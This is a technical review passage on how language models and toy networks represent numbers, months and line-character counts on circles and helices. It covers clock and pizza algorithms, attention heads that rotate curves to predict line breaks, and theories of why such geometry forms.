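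But a gated MLP makes the pizza easier as well. Suppose both readings come from the midpoint (x, y) of the two input points, with the pizza factor m = cos(w(a−b)/2). Multiplying such readings can give

$$x^2-y^2=m^2\cos(w(a+b)),\qquad 2xy=m^2\sin(w(a+b))$$

This is a version of the pizza algorithm that uses exact squares instead of absolute values, and its factor is squared too. Mixed neurons could work this way if they give the two inputs matching phases.

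The split neurons therefore suggest that the model uses something like a clock for months, weekdays and hours. But Feucht and colleagues found that all 28 neurons are mixed on plain sums, perhaps because earlier layers have already begun to combine the two numbers. The same neurons might work more like a clock on one task and more like a pizza on another.

A split neuron also resembles an entry in a lookup table, since it responds most strongly to one combination of remainders. But only six neurons have period 5, too few for each of the 25 combinations of remainders after division by 5 to have its own neuron. The six must work together, as neurons do in the toy networks.

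### Why moving the month still changed the answer

These results are consistent with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's answer by moving the starting month or day to another point on its circle. They moved it at the token for that month or day, before the model did the addition.

Suppose we ask a model which month is six months after August, and move August to May's position on the circle. The model will answer November whether it rotates around the circle, converts May to 5 and adds 6 to get 11, or looks up "May" and "six" in a table. The intervention supports the claim that the model uses the circle, but it can't show which of these algorithms the model runs. The swaps into plain sums could distinguish them, because those swaps acted on the total.

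Engels and colleagues found a circle of answers in a late layer of Mistral, which fits this account too, since a model that converts a total to a month could arrange the results on a circle. Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays behave like seven separate states. That is also compatible with this account, because the model only has to tell the seven days apart to convert a day to a number.

### From 14 to February

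Nobody seems to have repeated the swaps or the neuron tests in another language model. Todd and colleagues used the same model as the original study. Haim and McNamee tested Mistral and Qwen as well as Llama, and found that changing an input works in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the answer at the last token works in the last third. All three models therefore seem to combine the inputs at some middle depth. The experiment doesn't show whether Mistral and Qwen compute a number such as 14 along the way, so Mistral might still add by rotating a circle of months.

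Feucht and colleagues also asked only about counting forward from a month. They did not ask, for example, which month is four months before July or how many months there are between July and September.

We know least about the last step, from 14 to February, which they left for future work. It is the only step specific to months, because it is the only one that involves the number 12. The model might subtract 12, look the answer up, or use a circle with period 12 that the probes missed. Many of the errors also arise in this step. Accuracy falls from 100 per cent for totals up to 12 to 68 per cent for totals from 13 to 24 and 31 per cent for totals from 25 to 36. This decline could come from a lookup table with better-learned entries for common totals, or from a calculation that becomes less reliable as the total grows. The method doesn't seem to carry over to explicit arithmetic modulo 7,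 12 or 24, where Llama-3.1-8B does worse, much as Engels and colleagues had found.

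## Do quantities that do not wrap around also lie on curves?

The number of characters on a line of text rises until the line ends, rather than cycling as weekdays and last digits do. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also represents this count on a curve. The model detects when a line is nearly full by rotating that curve relative to a second one.

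### When to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a language model must predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. The researchers' main example has a limit of 50 characters, and its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46.

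A person can see how much room is left, but the model receives tokens, which carry no label giving their length. It has to work out three quantities:

- the number of characters on the line so far (42)
- the width of the lines, which it can only infer from earlier ones (50)
- the length of the next word (9, with the space)

Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on prose rewrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

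### The curve for the character count

A linear probe reads the count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. That doesn't prove the model uses a straight line, and neither did GPT-J's nearly perfect line for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, and found that six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance between the averages. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three. The curve is open, with 1 and 150 at its two ends.

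Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they also found ten features that together cover the curve, each active over a range of character counts. At the word "called", for example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another covers 45 to 65. Mixing the two or three active features in the right proportions reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the features represent the count less precisely towards the end of a long line.

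The character count depends on the whole line, so the model has to compute it rather than look it up in an embedding table, as a toy network does with its numbers. Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the computation. A typical head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head in the first layer moves the activation almost along a single direction, so a curve forms only when the outputs of several heads are added. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

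### Turning one curve against another

An attention head computes a query vector from the activation at the current token and a key vector from the activation at an earlier one, using a separate table of weights for each. It then takes their dot product by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The larger the dot product, the more the head attends to the earlier token.

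In this task, the current token represents the character count on a curve, and each line break represents the width of the line before it on a similar curve. If we simplify both curves to circles with a period of 150 characters, each character corresponds to a turn of 2.4 degrees.

1. The count of 42 is at 100.8 degrees and the width of 50 is at 120 degrees.
2. The head's weights turn the circle of counts forward by 19.2 degrees, or eight characters. Now 42 lines up with 50.
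3. For a count i and a width k, the dot product is proportional to

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i+8-k)}{150}$$

4. This is largest when k − i = 8, so the head attends most strongly to the line break when eight characters remain. Its output then signals that the end of the line is close.

The same rotation works for 92 characters on a line of 100. If the character count and line length lay on straight lines through the origin, their dot product would be a multiple of the product of the two numbers. It would keep growing with either number rather than peak at a particular gap between them.

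The real curves have more dimensions, but the weights show the same pattern. In the archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) compare the directions that best identify each count and each width. Before the head's weights are applied, the closest matches are between equal counts and widths, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After they are applied, the best matches have a similarity close to 1 and pair each count with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

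Most curves can't slide along themselves like this, because no single weight matrix moves every point one step along, but a curve built from sines and cosines can, because the matrix only has to rotate each of its circles. Gurnee and colleagues tested how close the count curve is to one of these. They found that sines and cosines explain at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

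One head isn't enough, because its output can be the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. The model uses groups of about three such heads, each rotating the curve by a different amount. Each head's output lies almost along one direction, but their sum follows a two-dimensional curve where each number of remaining characters has its own position.

### Does the next word fit?

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions, with only slight curvature. Adding the two vectors therefore works like plotting a point on a map, with the remaining space along one axis and the length along the other. The model should break the line when the length is greater than the space, and a straight boundary separates those points from the rest. With eight characters left and nine needed, "aluminum" falls on the side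 that calls for a break. (The inequality printed in the paper is the wrong way round.)

On real text, a flat boundary fitted to the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a random place with a line break above a random place without one 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from wrong guesses about the next word. Gurnee and colleagues also say that something more complicated must happen when a word takes several tokens, but they did not work out what.

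### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers deleted the directions that encode the count from one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere.

They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same two tests worked on the two-dimensional curve for the characters remaining. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs, so they are hard to compare with the results for GPT-J's helix.

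The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some attention heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in a format for listing code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly pairs common in code, disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that drew more attention away tended to disrupt it more.

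The evidence for an algorithm is better here than for ordinary addition in GPT-J, where the step that combines two helices is still unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues found the corresponding step in the weights of particular attention heads, so they could check what those weights do to every pair of counts and widths.

### How close is this to the clock?

For a single circle, the attention head's dot product and the clock's final scoring step both compute the cosine of the difference between two angles. The clock's weights fix one of those angles, that of the candidate answer, whereas in Claude both angles depend on the text and the head compares them by taking the dot product of query and key. A one-layer toy network can't compare two input-dependent angles this way at the "=" sign, because the query there is the same for every sum.

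Combining several waves also helps for a similar reason. On the count curve, similarity falls as two counts move apart, becomes negative, and then rises again a little, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Ringing resembles the wrong answers that score well on one circle in a toy network. It has little effect on the model because softmax, which turns dot products into attention weights, gives the weaker peaks little weight.

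However, the clock adds two numbers and needs a point for their sum, while the line-breaking heads measure the gap between two numbers. Line lengths do not wrap around, so a single circle with a period of 150 would represent longer lines poorly. Claude also learned to break lines as a tiny part of learning to predict text, whereas a toy network is trained only on addition. Claude's heads have other functions too, which is why "@@" can disrupt them.

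Gurnee and colleagues list the modular-addition papers by Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues in their review of related research, among studies of how toy models represent numbers. They note that Claude's representation of the count is similarly helical. But in their account, the circles found in toy models played no role in the discovery. They began with probes for a straight line, made little progress, and suspected a curve only after finding features with overlapping ranges. They credit the idea that such curves should ripple to earlier work by Olah on feature manifolds.

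### Count curves in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The last column of the table shows how often the average activation turned in the model's usual direction when the count rose by one. By chance, this would happen about 50 per cent of the time.

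| Model | Best layer for a linear probe | R² of the probe | Variance in three components | Steps in the usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 57.7% |

The three newer models have a clear curve, but it takes up about three dimensions, compared with six in Claude, and the layers where it is easiest to read come later than in Claude. GPT-2 has at best a faint curve and is also bad at the task. Even its largest version predicted only 19.7 per cent of line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more than size, which is plausible but untested.

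In the three newer models, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the lines. But all the text had the same line width, so this period may reflect the range of counts in the experiment as much as any fixed property of the models. T-Tech presents the measurement as a link to the clock algorithm, but a steady turn is evidence only of the curve's shape, not of how the models compute with it.

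Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its curve. Deleting the three main components in layer 5 made the model much less accurate at placing line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model in two ways on lines of up to 150 characters and tested it on widths up to 300.

| | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
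|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict the text | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only to tidy the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Tidying the helix helped a good deal, even without any reward for correct line breaks, but ordinary training helped more and hardly tidied the helix. Copying the improved helix from either trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9. So the model depends on the curve, but the curve's untidiness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the model's mistakes.

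The comparison of two curves also appears in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, had it write sentences with a given number of words. They found three heads in layer 18 that respond more strongly as the end of the sentence approaches, each over a different stretch. The same heads help when the model must infer a length. Given two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will end at the same point. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end close to the shorter length.

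In these heads, the keys for different target lengths lie on one curve and the queries for different positions lie on another. For two of the three heads, the best match is between a position and the target length equal to it, and the similarities show the same ringing as in Claude. The evidence that the heads compare curves is this alignment, since the interventions replaced whole activations and did not rotate a curve. Two of the three authors also worked on the Claude study, so the confirmation is not fully independent. Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled the end of a sentence, and found the last words of tweets, the ends of DNA sequences and the edges of cells in plain-text tables.

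Other quantities that don't wrap around also lie on curves. Gurnee and colleagues saw similar shapes in how Claude represents the row and column numbers of tables, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* lists a helix representing 199 years in Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has yet traced how a model compares values on these curves, as was done for line breaks.

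## Do the curves form for the same reason in toy networks and language models?

A toy network's circles presumably form because they help it do the modular addition it is trained on. In a language model, representations of the months might form a ring because of how people write about months, without any arithmetic. Both explanations predict sines and cosines, but they predict different circles.

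### A solution written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that make a small network add modulo p without any training. The network has no attention and no embedding table, it receives the two numbers side by side, and its neurons square their pre-activations instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency, with a phase φ for the first number and ψ for the second. Its output is

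$$\big(\cos(wa-\varphi)+\cos(wb-\psi)\big)^2 = 1+\tfrac12\cos(2wa-2\varphi)+\tfrac12\cos(2wb-2\psi)+\cos(w(a+b)-\varphi-\psi)+\cos(w(a-b)-\varphi+\psi)$$

The neuron's output weight for an answer c is cos(wc − φ − ψ). Multiplying this by the fourth term above gives ½cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's score, plus a remainder. The phases cancel in the score because the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Everything else in the product still contains φ or ψ, so summing over many neurons with random phases nearly cancels those parts, while the scores add up.

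Gromov used every frequency. With equal weights and p = 113, the scores add up to 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. No wrong answer scores close to the right one, unlike in a network with only five circles, where some do.

Gradient descent found nearly the same solution as the hand-written one. In the trained networks, the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases. These networks needed fewer neurons than the hand-written solution for perfect accuracy, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do. They also grokked without weight decay or any other regularisation, while the transformers of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without it.

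### Why each neuron has one frequency

Other weights can fit the same table of sums without sparse waves, so fitting the table doesn't explain why training favours waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, propose an explanation based on the margin. The margin on one sum is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and a network's margin is the smallest of these over the whole table. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so a fair comparison between networks holds the total size of the weights fixed. The network that minimises the usual loss with very slight regularisation has close to the largest possible margin for its total weight size.

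For squaring neurons, a neuron's average contribution to the right answer's lead over the wrong ones is proportional to

$$\sum_{j\neq 0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where û(j), v̂(j) and ŵ(−j) measure how much of frequency j the neuron has in its weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. Only matching frequencies multiply each other. Suppose each set of weights has a budget of 1 for its squared size. If a neuron spends all three budgets on one frequency, the product is 1. If it divides them equally between two frequencies, each factor is 0.707 and the total is 2 × 0.707³ = 0.707. Over all 56 frequencies for p = 113, the total is only 0.134. A neuron therefore does best with a single frequency, and it makes no difference which.

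The network as a whole must also score the right answer above the highest-scoring wrong one. On any single circle, the right answer leads the 112 wrong ones by an average of 113/112, or about 1.01. A weighted average of several circles has the same average lead, so its smallest lead can't be more than 1.01. Equal weights on all 56 frequencies reach this limit, whereas the five circles of Nanda and colleagues' main network would reach only 2.41/5 = 0.48. Morwani and colleagues prove that a network with the largest margin has single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency, provided it has at least 4(p − 1) neurons.

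The networks in the theorem use every frequency, as Gromov's do, but the transformers use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues attribute the smaller number to the transformers' trained embedding table, which the networks in the theorem lack. So the margin explains why neurons specialise, but not why a transformer uses only five frequencies.

The theorem also assumes squaring neurons, training on the complete table, and an unusual measure of weight size. Networks trained modulo 71 under these assumptions have almost pure single-frequency neurons. In ReLU networks with ordinary regularisation, the strongest frequency has about 90 per cent of the power in a typical neuron's input weights, so the result seems to hold approximately there too. The theorem doesn't directly cover Gromov's networks, which minimised squared error without regularisation and still learned the waves.

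### Shuffles as well as sums

The margin argument extends to other operations that combine two things into a third. One example is combining shuffles of five cards, of which there are 120. One shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle, but unlike in addition, the order matters. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. There are several such representations, and those that can't be split into smaller ones are called irreducible.

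Morwani and colleagues set out to explain why networks trained on such tables use these representations, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had reported. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two inputs by the inverse of the matrix for a possible answer, then scores that answer by the product's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The right answer has the highest trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle t has trace 2cos t, so the score is the same one the clock uses.

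For shuffles of three, four or five objects, the largest margin requires each neuron to use one representation and the network as a whole to use every representation except a trivial one. Trained networks came close to this. For some other tables, each neuron still uses one representation, but the network may need only some of them.

This supports a claim about the weights, but it is weaker support for the claim that the algorithm is matrix multiplication. Clock and pizza networks both have neurons with a single frequency, but can combine the inputs differently. Similarly, for shuffles, knowing that the weights belong to one representation does not establish how the network combines the inputs.

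### Why not 96 dimensions?

A well-known theory of classification seems to rule out circles. In neural collapse, a network trained for a long time on K equally common classes places them equally far apart, at the greatest possible distance. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron, so K classes need K − 1 dimensions. Addition modulo 97 would therefore need 96 dimensions, whereas a circle uses two.

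*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains the circle as an effect of weight decay. When the output weights are the product of two layers, weight decay penalises their nuclear norm. With vectors of length 1, this norm is 96.5 for the 96-dimensional arrangement and 13.9 for a circle, a difference of 82.6. The circle separates the answers less, which raises the loss by about 0.24 if the logits lie between −1 and 1. Weight decay therefore favours the circle once its strength exceeds 0.24/82.6, or about 0.003. As the number of answers grows, the difference in norm grows but the increase in loss stays bounded, so the threshold falls.

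However, they compare only these two arrangements. With logits ten times as large, the 96-dimensional arrangement has a loss of 0.004, but one circle has a loss of 2.5 because neighbouring answers score almost the same. Five circles would occupy ten dimensions and could separate neighbouring answers far better than one circle. Their penalty would be 31.1, less than a third of the penalty for 96 dimensions. Nanda and colleagues found an arrangement closer to this one. So the argument makes it plausible that weight decay keeps the number of dimensions low, but it doesn't show that the best number is two.

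Tan and colleagues also argue that the output weights form their circle first. After that, every correction to the embeddings lies in the plane of that circle, and weight decay shrinks any part of them outside it. This is a reasonable explanation of why the embeddings end up in a plane, but the argument that they then form a circle has a gap. In the simplified model, the network adds two embeddings and compares the total directly with the direction of each answer. Tan and colleagues assume that the total points at half the summed angle, but for about half of all pairs it points the opposite way. For example, one of their solutions for p = 5 places the embedding of 0 at 0 degrees and that of 2 at 288 degrees. Their total points to 324 degrees, but the direction of the correct answer, 2, is 144 degrees. The pizza algorithm avoids this problem by using absolute values, which the simplified model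 leaves out.

### From word counts to a ring of months

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the ring of months from how often words occur near each other. They begin with word embeddings, an older and much simpler kind of model that has one vector for each word and learns only from such counts. For words i and j, the relevant score is

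$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where P_ij is how often the two words occur near each other and P_iP_j is how often they would do so by chance. Training produces vectors whose dot products approximate these scores. The directions in which the vectors spread most then come from the eigenvectors of the table of scores. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table, when multiplied by it, only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so.

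Now suppose that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and March have the same score as October and December. Write C(d) for the score at a distance of d months. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted one place along, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a table is circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves:

1. Take the wave cos(2πkj/12), where j is the number of the month.
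2. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for month i, the sum of C(d)cos(2πk(i−d)/12) over all twelve shifts d.
3. Expand each cosine of a difference into cos(2πki/12)cos(2πkd/12) + sin(2πki/12)sin(2πkd/12).
4. The sine parts cancel, because a shift forwards has the same score as an equal shift backwards.
5. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant:

$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}$$

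The same steps work for the sine wave, with the same constant. Each frequency from 1 to 5 therefore contributes a sine and a cosine of equal strength, which together place the months on a circle. (At k = 6, the sine is zero for every month, so only the cosine is left.)

### Why the ring follows the calendar

The derivation so far allows a ring for any frequency, including the k = 5 ring, where the order is 0, 5, 10, 3 and so on. Which ring stands out depends on the eigenvalues. Suppose the score halves with each extra month of distance, from 64 for a month with itself, through 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, to 1 for months on opposite sides of the year. For k = 1 this gives

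$$64+2(32\times0.866+16\times0.5+8\times0-4\times0.5-2\times0.866)-1\approx127$$

and for all six frequencies:

| Frequency k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 127 | 63 | 39 | 27 | 23 | 21 |

The slowest non-constant wave, k = 1, is strongest because it changes little between neighbouring months, where the scores are highest. At k = 6, the wave changes sign from each month to the next, so the high scores for neighbours weaken it. The constant wave, k = 0, disappears when we subtract the average. A plot of the two strongest components therefore shows the k = 1 ring, in calendar order.

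The most visible ring is in calendar order because of how people write about months. If months five apart had the highest scores instead, the 127 would belong to k = 5, and the most visible ring would have the scrambled order.

Karkada and colleagues measured the scores in English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion words. As in the example, the scores depend mainly on distance and fall off roughly exponentially. Only the score of a month with itself doesn't fit the curve. This doesn't affect the order of the eigenvalues, because changing the 64 in the example would raise or lower them all by the same amount. The predicted rings match the word embeddings and also the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

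"May" sits out of place on the ring of months in the word embeddings, presumably because "may" is also a common verb. It is also out of place in Gemma when the prompt is only the month's name, but the distortion fades with the prompt "The month of the year is May". Years form an open curve, as the theory also predicts. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. Arithmetic gives no reason for a misplaced May or a kink in the 1940s, so these details are also good evidence that text shapes the curves.

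### Too little room

Correlated words don't always produce a ring. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes an experiment in which autoencoders encoded twelve artificial features, correlated like the months, in twelve or fewer dimensions and then rebuilt them. A ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, placed them in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each its own direction when it had twelve.

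The circle saves space by letting related features help reconstruct each other. In autoencoders trained on word co-occurrence in Wikipedia passages, the presence of "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". Weight decay encourages this sharing because a solution that uses m shared dimensions needs a total squared weight of about m, while recovering each feature separately needs about one per feature.

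So limits on size probably matter for both kinds of circle, though Tan and colleagues' argument for toy networks also rests on weight decay favouring few dimensions. But these limits only push a network to represent things compactly. The structure that lets it do so comes from the sums in toy networks and from correlations between words in language models.

### Bends and what they are good for

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a more general account that covers months, years and colours. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them. If each value has its own direction in the model, and the direction changes continuously with the value, then a cycle of values forms a closed loop and a range forms an open curve. If the similarity of nearby directions also depends only on the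 distance between their values, then length along the curve is proportional to distance between values, however much the curve bends.

This shows what shape follows if a model meets these conditions, but training still has to produce those conditions. The word statistics provide one way, because scores that depend on distance become dot products that also depend on distance.

Modell and colleagues also point out that the rings of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, which look flat in a two-dimensional plot, bend up and down in three dimensions. Their working hypothesis is that the bends let later layers calculate more with weighted sums. On a flat ring, a weighted sum that picks out July gives June and August 0.87 of July's score. Adding the second wave (k = 2) at equal strength lowers this to 0.68. But the word statistics already produce a second wave, with half the eigenvalue of the first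 in the example. So the bends, like the ripples in the curves for character counts, could be useful without having formed for that reason.

### What each task leaves undecided

When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by 5 only relabels a toy network's table of sums. The task therefore favours no frequency, and the starting weights help determine which frequencies the network learns. Tan and colleagues reach the same conclusion within their model, where every nonzero multiplier gives an equally good circle.

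Multiplying by 5 also works for months, although 12 isn't prime. On the clock, 8 + 6 = 2 becomes 4 + 6 = 10, which is also correct. If a language model formed its month ring purely to add modulo 12, the k = 5 ring would do as well as the calendar ring. For weekdays, three different rings would work equally well. But Engels and colleagues found both months and weekdays in calendar order in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama. If each model had chosen at random among the rings that work, the chance of all six being in calendar order would be about 1 in 216. This isn't quite conclusive, because questions about the next month are surely more common in text than questions about five months later, so calculation might favour calendar order too, though the word statistics predict it directly.

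Counts of how often pairs of symbols occur together predict no circle for a toy network. In the full table of sums, each first number occurs exactly once with each second number, and each input occurs exactly once with each answer, so the counts are flat. Flat counts give every frequency the same eigenvalue, which places all the numbers at equal distances from each other, much as in neural collapse. The structure of addition appears only in combinations of both inputs and the answer, so the network has to learn its circles from these. Fourier analysis applies to both toy networks and language models because both have a pattern that stays the same when all the numbers, or all the months, are shifted. But the pattern in toy networks is the rule for addition, while in language models it is how often words occur together.

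### Tests of where a circle came from

A model doesn't need to calculate with months to form a ring of them. Word embeddings have no layers that could add a number to a month, but they still have the ring. GPT-2 has it too, though it does no better than guessing on month sums. Calculation might still strengthen or change a ring that is already there.

Another way is to change the statistics. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. If the ring came entirely from the twelve-by-twelve table, it should have disappeared. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, it survived, with the months in the right order. (They left May out of this plot because of its double meaning.)

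They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August, so the time of year affects which words occur together across the whole vocabulary. Deleting 144 of 625 million scores hardly changes a pattern that so many words share. They checked this by building embeddings from only the twelve months and a few helper words, again without the scores between months. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

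This direct test of the ring's origin supports a statistical explanation, though not the simple one in which months form a ring because they are mentioned together. The failure of the number words also suggests that the ring did not come from arithmetic, since those are the words one would expect to matter if it did. But the test used word embeddings, and a language model has many more layers in which training could reshape the ring.

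Fu and colleagues edited the training text and also trained networks only on sums, and their results suggest that both origins are possible for numbers in transformers. A comparable experiment for months would edit the training text so that months five apart occur in similar contexts, while keeping all statements about dates and intervals correct. If word statistics determine the ring, the strongest ring should then follow the order 0, 5, 10, 3 and so on. If it stayed in calendar order, something other than those statistics would have to explain that order.
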